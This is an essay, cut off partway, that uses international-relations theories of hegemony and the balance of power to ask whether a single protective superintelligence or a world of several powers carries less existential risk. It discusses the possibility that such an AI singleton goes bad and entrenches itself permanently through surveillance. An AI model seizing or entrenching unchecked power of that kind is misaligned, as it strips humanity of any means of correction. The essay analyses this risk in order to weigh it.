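# What theories of hegemony and the balance of power show about the risks of a single protective superintelligence and of a world of many powers

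## What is being compared, and what the terms mean

International relations is the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another. One of its oldest disputes is whether wars and collapses are less common with one dominant state, two, or several. Writers on artificial intelligence disagree about a similar question. Some hope that a single superintelligent AI, meaning one far more capable than any human at nearly every task, could protect humanity permanently if its builders aligned it with human interests. Others think people would be safer with several powers, each able to check the rest.

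The questions are whether total existential risk would be lower under one permanent protective authority or under several powers, and what we can learn about this from the history of states. Existential risk is the chance that humanity dies out or permanently loses most of what its future could have held. We have to compare total risk because an authority could lower one risk while raising another. For example, it could end all war but have a one in five chance of becoming a permanent tyranny.

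The two arrangements also spread their risk differently over time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a world of several powers has a 0.1 percent chance each year of a catastrophe from which it cannot recover. Its chance of surviving $T$ years is $0.999^T$, which is about 90 percent after a century and 37 percent after a thousand years. Suppose also that a single protector has a 10 percent chance of being bad from the start and carries no risk afterward. The protector is then riskier over any period shorter than about 105 years and safer over longer ones. If the yearly risk is 0.01 percent instead, the crossover comes after more than a thousand years. This calculation is simplified, because a protector could go wrong later and the attempt to create one could itself start a war. The history of states is mainly useful for estimating the yearly risk. It is much less useful for estimating the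 10 percent figure, since no such protector has ever existed.

### Singletons and guardians

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the standard term for such an authority, "singleton". *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. Its powers include the ability to prevent any internal or external threat to its own existence and supremacy, and to control the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory.

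This definition is very broad. It covers a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, and a civilization with no ruler whose members had all come to accept the same basic values. One of Bostrom's examples is a friendly superintelligent machine, powerful enough that nothing else could threaten it or thwart its plans. Such a machine might work almost unnoticed, enforcing a few background conditions such as security and leaving people to run everything else. A *guardian* is a singleton of this kind, a superintelligent AI whose task is to protect humanity from catastrophe.

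According to Bostrom, all singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as dangerous arms races, in which each party acts sensibly for itself but everyone ends up worse off. The main drawback is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad with it. When one state among many stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system, other states can overtake it or intervene, its people can emigrate, and its reformers can point to a better example next door. None of these remedies would work against a bad singleton. Bostrom also thought a singleton might be perpetually stable if surveillance and other security technologies let it stop internal challenges from emerging, and such permanence would increase both the benefits of a good singleton and the harm from a bad one.

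### From anarchy to hierarchy

Theories about states classify systems by *polarity*, the number of great powers, or poles, in a system. A system with one pole is unipolar, one with two is bipolar, and one with three or more is multipolar. *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences* (Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth, 2009) gives the usual test: a pole commands an especially large share of the resources that states use to achieve their ends, and it excels in all the components of strength, which are population and territory, natural resources, economy, military, and competent institutions. The test is relative, so a state can stop being a pole without shrinking if other states grow.

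Scholars largely agree that there were four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. That one pole was the United States, which in 2006 had 46 percent of the combined GDP of seven major powers and 66 percent of their military spending. Scholars now disagree about whether the world is still unipolar, because some count China as a second pole.

Polarity measures what states have, while two other terms describe whether others obey them. *Anarchy*, in this field, means that no authority above the states can enforce rules on them. It does not imply disorder, since two countries that have traded peacefully for a century are still in anarchy if nobody could compel either to honor a treaty. *Hierarchy* means that one authority can command the others and enforce its commands.

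People often confuse unipolarity, hegemony, empire and a world state, though they lie at different points between anarchy and hierarchy. In *Unrest Assured*, a 2011 article on whether unipolarity is peaceful, Monteiro distinguishes unipolar systems from hegemonies and empires by how much the strongest state controls. A world state is more hierarchical than all three.

| Arrangement | What the strongest authority controls | Position | Historical example |
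| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unipolar system | Its own conduct; it influences other states but cannot command them all | Anarchy | The United States after the Cold War |
| Hegemony (strict sense) | The external behavior of all other states | Hierarchy in foreign affairs | None worldwide; Soviet control of Eastern Europe before 1989 comes close on a regional scale |
| Empire | The societies inside it, which are no longer legally equal states | Hierarchy inside, anarchy outside | Rome |
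| World state | Every society on Earth | Hierarchy everywhere | None |

A unipolar system counts as anarchic because the strongest state's lead is incomplete. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet Monteiro lists it among the states with a plausible chance of avoiding defeat in an all-out defensive war, even against the United States.

"Hegemony" is the most confusing of these terms. Many authors use it more loosely than Monteiro, for any state strong enough to set and uphold the rules of a system. Historians write of British hegemony between 1846 and 1914 in this loose sense, but Britain could not have told Russia or the United States whom to fight, so it was not a hegemon in Monteiro's sense. Arguments about hegemons in the loose sense are therefore arguments about anarchy, and they may not hold for a hegemon in the strict sense.

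Empires complicate the line in another way, because authority can vary in both depth and geographic extent. Rome controlled its provinces much more deeply than a strict hegemon would need to, but it had neighbors it could not command and for four centuries shared its part of the world with a rival empire in Iran, so it was not a singleton by Bostrom's definition. Even a government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach. In Bostrom's view, the nearest attempts at a world state are the League of Nations and the United Nations, both limited and each the product of a world war.

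A guardian would concentrate power more than any historical case. Kenneth Waltz (2000), the theorist who did most to make polarity central to the field, argued that changes in weaponry and in the number of poles had been large but had not transformed international politics. If they had, he added, the past "would no longer serve as a guide to the future." A guardian would be such a transformation, because it would end anarchy. Monteiro similarly says that his own theory would stop applying once a unipole became a hegemon. How much of the historical evidence applies to a guardian therefore depends on which of the mechanisms behind it require anarchy.

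### Two meanings of "stability"

Much of the older debate is about which number of powers is most "stable", a word that has meant both *durability*, or how long a system keeps the same number of poles, and *peace*. In a 1964 article arguing that a bipolar world is stable, Waltz defined stability as durability together with peaceful adjustment. By 1979 he had dropped peace from the definition, and in 1993 he called the earlier conflation a mistake. William Wohlforth combined the two again in 1999 to argue that a unipolar world would be both lasting and peaceful. Monteiro, who traces this history, avoids the word.

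A system can be durable without being peaceful. The multipolar system that ended in 1945 had lasted for centuries and stayed multipolar through the First World War, but it was often very violent. The bipolar system lasted about forty years and ended without a war between its two poles. The distinction matters even more for a guardian, because durability is desirable only if the guardian is good. A bad guardian that lasted forever would itself be an existential catastrophe, even if it kept the peace.

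### The Correlates of War data

Most statistical tests in this debate use one collection, the Correlates of War, which the political scientist J. David Singer and the historian Melvin Small began in the 1960s. Under its rules, which Sarkees sets out in *The COW Typology of War*, a war is sustained combat between organized armed forces with at least 1,000 battle-related deaths within twelve months. The list starts in 1816, after the Napoleonic Wars, and has four classes: wars between states, wars between a state and a non-state opponent abroad, wars within a state, and wars among non-state groups. Battle deaths include soldiers who died of wounds or of disease in the war theater, and exclude all civilians. Sources for the same war can differ by a factor of two or three, and where historians give only a total for casualties, the project assumes three wounded for every death. Sarkees calls the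 figures estimates, best read as a guide to relative magnitude. The list of wars between states in the Correlates of War Project's *COW War Data, 1816–2007* ends before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine.

The project also decides which political entities count as states, and its rule for the years before 1920 is Eurocentric. According to the Correlates of War Project's *State System Membership List Codebook* (2024), an entity in that period needed a population above 500,000 and diplomatic missions from both Britain and France. In *State Membership in the International System*, Fazal used treaties with other polities, found in British and French archives, to add a number of states to the list and give many others earlier entry dates.

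For the strength of states, researchers mostly use the project's composite index, CINC. The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)* covers 1816 to 2022 and has six indicators: military spending, military personnel, energy consumption, iron and steel production, urban population and total population. If $x_{ik}$ is state $i$'s amount of indicator $k$ in a given year, then

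$$\text{CINC}_i = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\frac{x_{ik}}{\sum_j x_{jk}}$$

A state with a fifth of the world total on every indicator scores 0.20. Researchers also use these shares to compute *capability concentration*, a measure of how unequally strength is spread among the great powers. The index is crude because it gives high scores for headcount and heavy industry, and data errors can distort it. A typing error in the figure for military personnel once gave Russia a score of 0.11 for 2000 instead of the correct 0.05.

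### What a theory may predict

With data of this kind a researcher can test at least four different predictions:

- how often wars start
- how many people they kill
- whether great powers fight one another
- whether the whole order collapses

Some theorists specify which outcome they mean. Deutsch and Singer (1964), for example, give the classical claim that both the frequency and the intensity of war should fall as a system moves from two poles toward many. Others don't specify, and people then quote a result about one outcome as if it also held for the others.

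The frequency of wars is very different from their severity. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (2025) covers the 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003 in the Correlates of War data. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle. The Second World War killed 16,634,907, about 2,100 times as many, but it counts as only one of the 95 outbreaks. Counting only the larger wars helps, but it shrinks the sample. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) sets the threshold at 26,625 battle deaths, which leaves the deadliest quarter. There were 19 such wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years. There were 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years, though this second rate is uncertain because it is based on so few wars.

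War between great powers is impossible by definition when there is only one great power, so its absence after 1991 is no evidence that unipolarity makes states peaceful. Similarly, every war under a world state would be a civil war, so the number of wars between states would fall to zero even if the fighting continued. Civil wars can be very large. For example, the Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle from 1946 onward.

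Collapse means the breakdown of an entire political order, not the fall of one member. Baden and Württemberg ceased to be independent states when they joined the new German Empire in 1871, but the European system continued.

Existential risk depends mainly on severity, great-power war and collapse. A typical war is a disaster for the people caught in it but does not threaten the species. Even in the Second World War, battle deaths were less than 1 percent of the world's population, so a war that endangered humanity would be far deadlier than any in the data. Great-power war matters because great powers hold most of the weapons that could make a war that deadly, and collapse matters because survivors would need working institutions to recover. The frequency of small wars matters indirectly, because some of them grow; the First World War began as an Austrian attack on Serbia. Several of the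 dangers a guardian would be there to prevent, such as an engineered pandemic, are not wars, so counting wars does not measure them.

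## The case that one dominant power keeps the peace

The modern version of this argument began with a question in economic history: why did the depression that started in 1929 become so much worse than earlier ones? The economist Charles Kindleberger (1973), in *The World in Depression*, answered that no country was both able and willing to stabilize the world economy. A stabilizer, in his account, has to supply five services:

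- a fairly open market for goods that exporters cannot sell elsewhere
- long-term lending that holds steady or rises when business is bad
- a fairly stable system of exchange rates
- coordination of countries' economic policies
- lending of last resort, meaning emergency cash during a panic, when nobody else will lend

On this account, Britain supplied such services before 1914 and the United States did so after 1945. Between the wars, Britain was unable to supply them and the United States was unwilling. Kindleberger concluded that "there has to be one stabilizer" (quoted in a review from the Independent Institute).

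Kindleberger's clearest example is the crisis of 1931. *The 1930s and the 1980s* (Kindleberger, 1988) describes how bank failures spread from Austria to Germany, Britain and Japan, and back to the United States. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks had just founded, tried to arrange loans for Austria but was too small. The Bank of England said it was too weak to lend more to Central Europe. The United States and France could have lent, but they had not yet accepted their international responsibilities. Kindleberger also thought speed mattered, because a lender of last resort may have to act within hours and a committee of countries rarely can. But he also saw that banks take more risks when they expect a rescue.

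This theory is about depressions and compares only three periods, and historians dispute its account of the British one. Eichengreen (1992), in *Golden Fetters*, calls Kindleberger's the dominant explanation of why the gold standard was stable before 1914, but he credits cooperation among central banks instead. In the Baring crisis of 1890, for example, the Bank of England itself borrowed gold from France and Russia. Goldstein (1988), in *The War/Hegemony Debate 2*, reports that Timothy McKeown thought trade opens up when the world is prosperous and closes in depressions, whether or not there is a leader.

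### From economics to war

In *War and Change in World Politics* (1981), the political scientist Robert Gilpin applies the idea of a leader to war. He argues that the distribution of power, a hierarchy of prestige, and rules that mostly suit the strongest create order among states even without a world government. By prestige he means a reputation for power, especially military power. If both sides in a dispute know who would win a war, the weaker side gives way without a fight. Gilpin therefore expects peace when the ranking of states is clear and no state challenges it.

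But reputations change more slowly than economies. A rival may grow faster than the leader for decades while borders, treaties and trade rules still reflect the outcome of the last great war. The rival then demands changes, which the leader refuses even though it can no longer impose its will. Eventually they fight what Gilpin calls a hegemonic war, which decides who will lead next.

Gilpin's model case is the war between Sparta and Athens, which the Greek historian Thucydides blamed on the growth of Athenian power and the alarm this caused in Sparta. According to *The Theory of Hegemonic War* (Gilpin 1988), Sparta led Greece while power came from farming and land armies, but trade, money and ships became more important after the Persian wars. Athens had reorganized its society to exploit them, but the Spartans feared that change would set off a revolt among the helots, the enslaved people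 who worked their land. The Spartans came to believe that Athens would keep gaining on them, and the only question left for them was when to fight. Some historians think Athenian power had already peaked, but the Spartans' belief was enough to lead them to war. The war exhausted both sides and opened the way for Macedonia to conquer Greece.

Gilpin concedes that the theory cannot predict when a hegemonic war will come, who will start it or who will gain from it, and that nobody can test it to a rigorous scientific standard. It also does not cover most wars, which he attributes to distrust and escalation. His leading state is also less generous than Kindleberger's. Other states may accept a leader because it won the last great war, because it provides security or a sound economy, or because they share its religion or ideology, but Gilpin says the last two reasons are usually weak or absent.

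Gilpin writes that no state has ever completely controlled an international system, and that if one did, change could not take place. In his account, leaders decline because economic and technological forces escape their control. His explanation of how peace gives way to war therefore applies only to a leader whose control is incomplete, a limit that is especially relevant to a singleton.

**Power transition theory**, which A. F. K. Organski proposed in 1958 and developed with Jacek Kugler in *The War Ledger* (1980), reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. Organski pictured the world as a pyramid with one dominant state at the top. States gain power mainly by industrializing, so the leader can do little to stop a populous country from catching up, and alliances can't make up the difference for long. War becomes likely when a challenger nearly matches the leader's strength and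 is dissatisfied with the existing order. While the leader is far ahead, a dissatisfied challenger would lose a war, and the leader has no reason to start one.

On this theory, equality between the top two states is dangerous, which is the opposite of what believers in a balance of power expect. The requirement that the challenger be dissatisfied is meant to explain why some transitions are peaceful. The United States overtook Britain without a war, and the usual explanation is that Americans were fairly content with the order Britain had built. But it is easy to call a challenger dissatisfied after it has gone to war, so a fair test of the theory needs a measure of dissatisfaction from before the war.

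In the third theory, the **long cycle** of George Modelski and William Thompson, world powers rise and fall in a regular cycle of about a century. Goldstein describes four phases. A global war produces a world power, which keeps order with its navy and its control of trade. Other states then begin to question its legitimacy, and power spreads among several competitors until another global war begins. Debt is one reason the world power declines. Karen Rasler and Thompson found that the winners of global wars could borrow cheaply, while Spain, which lost, declared bankruptcy six times between 1557 and 1647. But the winners' debts became permanent, and the cost of paying them weakened the position they had won.

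Modelski and Gilpin disagree about which wars count:

| War | Modelski's global wars | Gilpin's hegemonic wars | Leader afterward, according to Modelski |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1494–1517 | Yes | No | Portugal |
| 1579–1609 | Yes | No | Netherlands |
| Thirty Years' War, 1618–1648 | No | Yes | No change |
| 1688–1713 | Yes | No | Britain |
| 1792–1815 | Yes | Yes | Britain again |
| World wars, from 1914 | Yes | Yes | United States |

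The two lists share only two wars. Modelski emphasizes sea power, while Gilpin looks for wars that remade the whole political order, so the Thirty Years' War is on Gilpin's list but not Modelski's. Each list has at most five modern cases, and they are not independent, because each war shaped the order that led to the next. Goldstein adds that Modelski never explained why a cycle should take a century. Thompson later tested the long cycle statistically, and Edward Spiezio tested Gilpin's theory on Britain's period of leadership.

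These leaders were also much weaker than the word "hegemon" suggests. By Thompson's naval index, Britain had more than half of the world's capital warships in nearly every year from 1809 to 1834, but after that only in scattered years up to 1890.

All three theories imply that the peace a leader brings is temporary and ends in the kind of war that matters most for existential risk. In Modelski's list, a global war also comes before every period of leadership, because war determines who leads. Modelski hoped that something like an election could eventually replace war in that role. The American lead after 1991 is an encouraging exception, because no such war came before it.

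### Why a leader might pay for everyone

The usual explanation for why one state would take on the burden of keeping order for all comes from the economist Mancur Olson's work on public goods. A public good, such as sea lanes free of pirates, benefits everyone whether or not they helped pay for it, and one party's use leaves no less for the others.

Suppose that a public good is worth 100 to all states together and costs 40. A state that receives a share $s$ of the benefit gains by providing the good alone if

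$$100s > 40,$$

that is, if its share is above 40 percent. A state with half the benefit gets 50, pays 40 and comes out 10 ahead. It will pay even if nobody else contributes, and the others enjoy the remaining 50 for free. A state with 30 percent would get 30 for its 40 and lose 10, so it does nothing. If no state has more than 30 percent and they cannot cooperate, nobody provides the good and the world forgoes a net gain of 60.

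Olson called a group "privileged" if one member gains enough from a shared good to provide it alone. *Hegemonic stability theory* claims that international order and openness depend on one dominant state that supplies them, so it treats a world with a hegemon as a privileged group. The hegemon only has to be large enough that its own share of the benefits covers the expense of supplying them, and it doesn't have to be kind.

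In *The limits of hegemonic stability theory*, the political scientist Duncan Snidal (1985) distinguishes this benevolent version from a coercive one, in which the leader makes the others pay. In the example, a leader with a 30 percent share and the power to tax could collect 20 from the others and add 20 of its own, for a gain of 10 to itself and 50 to the others. It could also collect 65 from them, which would raise its own gain to 55 and cut theirs to 5. Everyone is better off in both cases than without the good, so we can infer little from the existence of order about how a leader treats its subjects.

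Some critics doubted that a selfish hegemon would want open trade. John Conybeare argued that a very large economy can gain by taxing imports, because foreign sellers who depend on its market will lower their prices. Gowa (1989), in *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups*, replied that, for the sake of longer-run gains, a hegemon may choose not to exploit its market power, and cited estimates of what Britain gave up by choosing free trade. Donald McCloskey estimated the loss at no more than 4 percent of national income. Douglas Irwin estimated it at about 0.5 percent in the very short run, and found that Britain gained overall once other countries' tariff cuts were included.

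### Small groups and institutions

Snidal's main objection is that the theory assumes states cannot act together. Suppose a good is worth 100 in total and costs 40, and two states receive 30 and 20 percent of the benefit. Neither would pay 40 alone, but together they receive 50, so they could provide the good and share a gain of 10. If they split the gain evenly, the first state pays 25 and the second pays 15. Because such cooperation is likely to be possible, Snidal concludes that the theory may be wrong and that the decline of a hegemon need not end cooperation.

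Hovi and Rasch (1986), in *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, accepted this conclusion but thought Snidal had defended it badly, and offered a different model to support it. *From Traditional to Institutionalized Hegemony* proposes a practical version of the idea, in which a few powerful countries could act as a "group hegemon" in global crises if an institution makes them keep their agreements.

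Gowa defends hegemonic theory by arguing that the condition "if they can agree" is hard to meet. States watch and anticipate one another, and each knows things about its own interests that the others don't. In the example, the smaller state will accept any price below 20, so it has a reason to claim that the good is worth only 12 to it. If the larger state claims that the good is worth only 25 to it, their stated benefits add up to 37, less than the cost, and the talks may fail even though both would have gained. If the other half of the benefit goes to five states with 10 percent each, the state with 20 percent might also refuse to pay, hoping that two of those five will take its place.

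These difficulties grow as power spreads. When a hegemon receives half the benefit, nobody has to bargain. If ten states each receive 10 percent, at least five of them have to contribute before all the contributors can gain.

Snidal also objected that many of these benefits are not public goods. For instance, countries can exclude a non-contributor from their markets, and the threat of this gives it a reason to contribute. The objection is much weaker for protection against human extinction, because nobody can exclude a country from that protection.

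Robert Keohane made a different case against the need for a hegemon. In *The demand for international regimes* (Keohane, 1982), he shifted the focus from the state that supplies international rules to why other states want them. In *After Hegemony* (1984), he argued that institutions can outlast the hegemon that built them. He relied on the repeated *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each side does better by cheating in any single round, but both do better if they keep cooperating.

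To see how this works, suppose that cooperation earns each state 3 a year. A state that cheats gets 5 in the first year, but then trust collapses and it gets 1 a year from then on. If it values next year's income at a fraction $\delta$ of this year's, cooperating is at least as good as cheating when

$$\frac{3}{1-\delta} \ge 5 + \frac{\delta}{1-\delta},$$

which simplifies to $\delta \ge 0.5$. A state that gives next year at least half the weight of this year will cooperate without any hegemon to force it. This works only if the others notice the cheating, and here institutions help by setting clear rules and gathering information about who is following them.

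Institutions are also cheaper to keep than to create. Suppose that setting up the institution accounts for 25 of the 40 in the earlier example. Once a hegemon has paid that, upkeep costs 15, and a state with a 30 percent share would now pay for it alone. The International Monetary Fund and the postwar trade agreements survived after the United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971.

The defenders had answers to this as well. Keohane's *After Hegemony* explained how institutions last, but most of the ones he studied had begun under American leadership, and Gowa stressed the word "After" in his title. She also argued that reputation is a less reliable safeguard than it seems, because a government known to trust others on their past record invites them to cheat it.

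I think this exchange suggests that a hegemon helps states cooperate but isn't necessary for cooperation. However, Keohane's mechanism doesn't protect against a catastrophic act that leaves nobody able to retaliate, because states in the repeated game cooperate out of fear of what happens in later rounds.

### Wohlforth's case for a single pole

By the 1990s the debate had moved back to security. Many scholars expected other states to ally against the United States once the Soviet Union was gone. Wohlforth (1999), in *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, argued that a world with one great power would be durable and peaceful. He claimed that unipolarity would remove two problems that had troubled every earlier system, rivalry for leadership and alliances against the leader, though it would not end all conflict. With later additions, the argument has four steps.

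**Nobody competes for first place.** Rising states fight for leadership when they have some hope of winning it, and in 1999 Wohlforth expected no state to be able to challenge the United States for many decades. Ikenberry and colleagues report that in 2004 the United States spent more than six times as much on military research and development as Germany, Japan, France and Britain combined. Its military budget was about 4 percent of GDP in 2006, compared with nearly 10 percent at the height of the Cold War, so the lead was also fairly cheap to maintain.

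**Balancing is too difficult for the other powers.** *Balancing* means arming or allying against the strongest or most threatening power. Stephen Brooks and Wohlforth argued in 2008 that it would long remain "prohibitively costly" for the other major powers. A 2011 journal issue on their book *World Out of Balance* discusses this judgment. In 2006 the other six major powers had a larger combined GDP than the United States, but without Britain they would have fallen just short, and four of the six were American allies. Each potential member of a balancing coalition would also prefer that others bear the expense and danger, so the public-goods problem now helps the leader. When France, Germany and a few others opposed the Iraq war in 2003, their efforts led only to a small meeting that critics mocked as the "chocolate summit".

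**The leader calms local disputes.** Two neighbors can arm only for defense and still frighten each other into an arms race, which theorists call the *security dilemma*. An outside protector can ease this problem. Defenders of American primacy, quoted in the Cato Institute's *Security Threats in Contemporary World Politics*, say that American alliances deter states from trying to dominate their regions, make partners feel safe enough to arm less, and give Washington leverage to stop those partners from provoking others.

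**One dominant power makes status less ambiguous.** Wohlforth adds in *Unipolarity, Status Competition, and Great Power War* (2009) that states also fight over rank. These disputes are most likely when different measures of power give different rankings. Before 1914, Britain had the strongest navy, Germany had perhaps the best army and Russia had the most people, so each could claim a higher place than the others would grant. When one state leads on every measure, the second-ranked states have less reason to think they can win equality with it by force. Gilpin makes a similar point about prestige, but Wohlforth treats status as something states want for its own sake.

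The absence of rivalry and the clarity of status depend almost entirely on the leader's strength. So does the difficulty of balancing against the leader, although states might find even a very difficult alliance worthwhile if the leader threatened them all. But the leader has to choose to calm local disputes. A state can be far stronger than all others and still bring its troops home, and Wohlforth named American withdrawal as the main threat to the system.

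Wohlforth later gave more weight to the leader's decision to provide security in the most important regions. In *Article Review 17* (Wohlforth, 2012), a response to Monteiro's argument that a sole great power brings wars of its own, he conceded that this decision has to be part of the explanation for why major powers have fought so little, because the lack of rivalry and balancing does not fully explain it. He also conceded that his earlier theory covered only conflict among major powers and did not explicitly address smaller ones.

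The evidence for all four steps comes from one period with one leader, a democracy with nuclear weapons and many rich allies. Wohlforth acknowledges in his chapter that many scholars doubt whether unipolarity caused the low level of military competition among major powers. Scholars also disagree about whether the period is over. In *The Myth of Multipolarity*, Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) argue that the American lead has shrunk but survives, and that other countries still cannot match it by building up their forces or forming alliances. According to a reply from the Cato Institute, the existence of balancing matters more than its intensity, and China already keeps the United States fully occupied.

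## The case that rival powers checking one another are safer

Wohlforth treated balancing as a danger that a strong enough leader could escape. Another group of theorists thinks balancing keeps everyone else safe. They agree that only other powers can restrain a great power, but some favor many great powers and others favor exactly two.

### Why states resist a would-be master

Mearsheimer (1990) argues in *Back to the Future* that under anarchy, a state that trusts the wrong neighbor may never recover, so each state has to provide for its own survival.

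Suppose state A has a strength of 40, and B and C have 30 each. If A conquers B and absorbs its strength, A has 70 and C has little hope of resisting. If C joins B before that happens, they have 60 against 40. C therefore has a reason to defend B even if it dislikes B and cares nothing for the system as a whole. Waltz did not expect any particular balance to last, but he predicted that when one broke down, states would sooner or later form another.

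Defenders of balancing say that it keeps states independent and that a great power that turns tyrannical can ruin only the part of the world it controls. Mearsheimer lists six bids to dominate Europe, all of which failed: those of Charles V, Philip II, Louis XIV, revolutionary and Napoleonic France, imperial Germany and Nazi Germany. But balancing was only part of the reason, because conquest also tends to cost more than it brings in. Outside modern Europe, balancing has often failed. In Europe it was slow and bloody. The first four coalitions against revolutionary and Napoleonic France collapsed, and stopping Germany took two world wars.

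Powers can check one another without good intentions. Mearsheimer thinks every state would like to be the hegemon, since a hegemon has no serious challenger to fear, so each power blocks the others from a position it wants for itself. Balancing therefore appeals to anyone who doubts that a supreme authority would stay benevolent. Waltz also warned against assuming that government ends mass violence. The most destructive wars of the century after Napoleon's defeat took place inside states, and estimates of the dead in China's Taiping Rebellion reach 20 million.

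However, balancing works only while other powers can still resist. The argument is a reason for them to stop a singleton from forming, but it offers no remedy once one exists.

### Deutsch and Singer's case for many powers

The classic argument for a larger number of powers comes from Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability*. In their definition, which the reading notes *deutsch and singer multiple power* (2008) reproduce, a system is stable if it keeps its essential characteristics, no single nation becomes dominant, most members survive, and large-scale war does not occur. By this definition, a system under a single guardian would be unstable even if the guardian kept perfect peace. Their conclusion, which compares many powers with two, therefore cannot settle whether many are better than one.

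The argument rests on arithmetic. A group of $n$ great powers contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, and a power that divides its attention equally among its rivals gives each one a share of $1/(n-1)$.

| Great powers | Pairs | Share of attention for each rival |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 10 | 25% |
| 8 | 28 | 14% |

More pairs of powers are supposed to help because an opponent on one issue is then an ally on the next. In a two-power world, as Wayman explains the reasoning in *Bipolarity and War*, every dispute sets the same two sides against each other, until each regards the other simply as the enemy. States that belong to neither side can also mediate, as France did in a small way when it offered Paris for talks between the United States and North Vietnam in 1968. But Wayman points out that governments can also exploit overlapping disputes. The Soviet Union, whose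 communism had little appeal in the Arab world, won friends there by arming militant states against Israel.

Divided attention is supposed to slow arms races. Deutsch and Singer had in mind the model of Lewis Fry Richardson, in which each state adds weapons in response to its rivals' weapons and holds back because of the cost. In a simplified version, a state's stock of arms $x$ changes at the rate

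$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \frac{k}{n-1}\sum_j y_j - ax,$$

where $y_j$ is the stock of rival $j$, $k$ is the strength of the reaction at full attention, and $a$ is the drag from cost. Let $k$ be 0.3 and $a$ be 0.1. Two equal powers then race without limit, because 0.3 is greater than 0.1. If there are five powers and only two of them are arming against each other, each reacts with a strength of $0.3/4 = 0.075$, which is less than 0.1, and the race dies down.

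This works only for an isolated quarrel. If all five powers arm at once, each reacts to all four rivals, at a quarter of full strength for each one. Those reactions add up to 0.3 again, so the race is as fast as it was between two powers. Europe before 1914 looked more like this general race.

There is a further difficulty, which is that the number of pairs rises while attention falls. If the risk of war in a pair is proportional to the attention its members give each other, the expected number of wars is proportional to

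$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}\times\frac{1}{n-1}=\frac{n}{2},$$

so five powers would have 2.5 times as many wars as two. Perhaps a war needs both sides to be absorbed in the quarrel, so that the risk depends on the square of attention. The expected number is then proportional to $n/(2(n-1))$, and five powers would have about 0.6 times as many wars as two. The case for many powers depends on how steeply the danger falls as attention falls, and arithmetic cannot tell us that.

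Deutsch and Singer also conceded that a multipolar system would destroy itself in the long run, though they expected a tight two-power system to do so sooner. That concession matters a good deal when comparing a multipolar system with a single protective superintelligence that is supposed to be permanent.

### The case for exactly two

Waltz argued in 1964, and again in 1979, that divided attention is a danger. A government with many rivals has to guess who will oppose it and who will stand aside, and it may guess wrong. If one of five great powers is thinking of attacking another, each of the other three might join the attack, resist it or stay out. That makes $3^3 = 27$ possible line-ups, compared with one when there are only two great powers.

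Mearsheimer counts pairs of powers, as Deutsch and Singer do, but regards each pair as another place where war could start. He counts five major and two minor powers in Europe before the First World War, with six seriously hostile relationships among them. He counts five major and seven minor powers before the Second, with thirteen such relationships. These conflicts were connected, so a war between one pair could set off wars between others.

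He adds that several powers can gang up on one, or a strong one can bully a weak one. In 1938 Germany bullied Austria into surrender and Czechoslovakia into giving up the Sudetenland. It then partitioned the rest of Czechoslovakia with Polish and Hungarian help, and Poland with the Soviet Union. Each success made Germany harder to deter. Germany also misjudged its opponents in both world wars. In 1914 it was unsure whether Britain would fight, in 1939 it hoped Britain and France would not, and both times it failed to foresee that the United States would.

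When there are only two superpowers, each knows who its main enemy is. A superpower that falls behind cannot look for an ally of its own size, so it has to build up its own strength, which Mearsheimer considers more reliable than diplomacy. A superpower can also restrain its allies because it doesn't depend on them, as the United States did in 1956 when it forced Britain and France to give up their seizure of the Suez Canal.

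When one superpower expands, it is also clear who must respond, because only the other is strong enough. Waltz admitted that this makes superpowers overreact to small threats, but he thought overreaction a lesser evil than miscalculation. Overreaction can still do great harm, as the Americans found in Vietnam.

Mearsheimer thinks that peace depends on the relative strength of the great powers as well as their number. He argues that equal powers are safer than unequal ones, and he credits equality for the long periods of peace in Europe from 1815 to 1853 and from 1871 to 1914. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he ranked a system of two powers as the safest, one of several well-matched powers as more dangerous, and one of several powers with one strong enough to try to dominate the others as the most dangerous.

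Mearsheimer's main evidence is the contrast between the first and second halves of Europe's twentieth century. The world wars killed some 50 million Europeans, while the two small European conflicts from 1945 to 1990 killed at most about 15,000 people. But this is a single case, and it leaves out the wars that the superpowers fought or fueled elsewhere, including those in Korea and Vietnam. Bipolarity, rough military equality and nuclear weapons also arrived in Europe at nearly the same time, so we cannot tell from the contrast which of them kept the peace. Mearsheimer says that their relative importance cannot be stated precisely, and that the case for bipolarity rests mainly on deduction.

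Nuclear weapons, rather than the number of powers, could explain much of it. When both sides have arsenals that can survive an attack, a somewhat larger force gives little advantage, and misjudging who will join a war matters less because an extra ally can't prevent retaliation.

### Following allies into war, or leaving the fight to them

Powers in a multipolar system rely on alliances, and alliances can fail in two opposite ways. *Chain-ganging* means following a reckless ally into war because its defeat would be a disaster. *Buck-passing* means leaving others to stop an aggressor. Waltz thought multipolar systems were prone to both. He saw chain-ganging in 1914 and buck-passing in the 1930s. But a theory that allows for both can explain almost anything, so in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (1990), Christensen and Snyder tried to work out when to expect each.

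Their answer depends on whether governments believe attack or defense has the advantage. If attack looks easy, a state has to help its ally immediately and in full, because the ally may be beaten within weeks. The state can save its strength and wait if defense looks easy, since the ally can probably hold out alone and even a victorious aggressor will be exhausted afterward.

Before 1914 most of the continental powers believed in attack. Germany planned to defeat France quickly and then turn on Russia. The plan left few German troops in the east, so Germany needed a strong Austria-Hungary and had to take risks to support it. France feared facing Germany alone, and in 1912 its defense minister complained to the Russian military attaché that Russia was responding too weakly to Austria.

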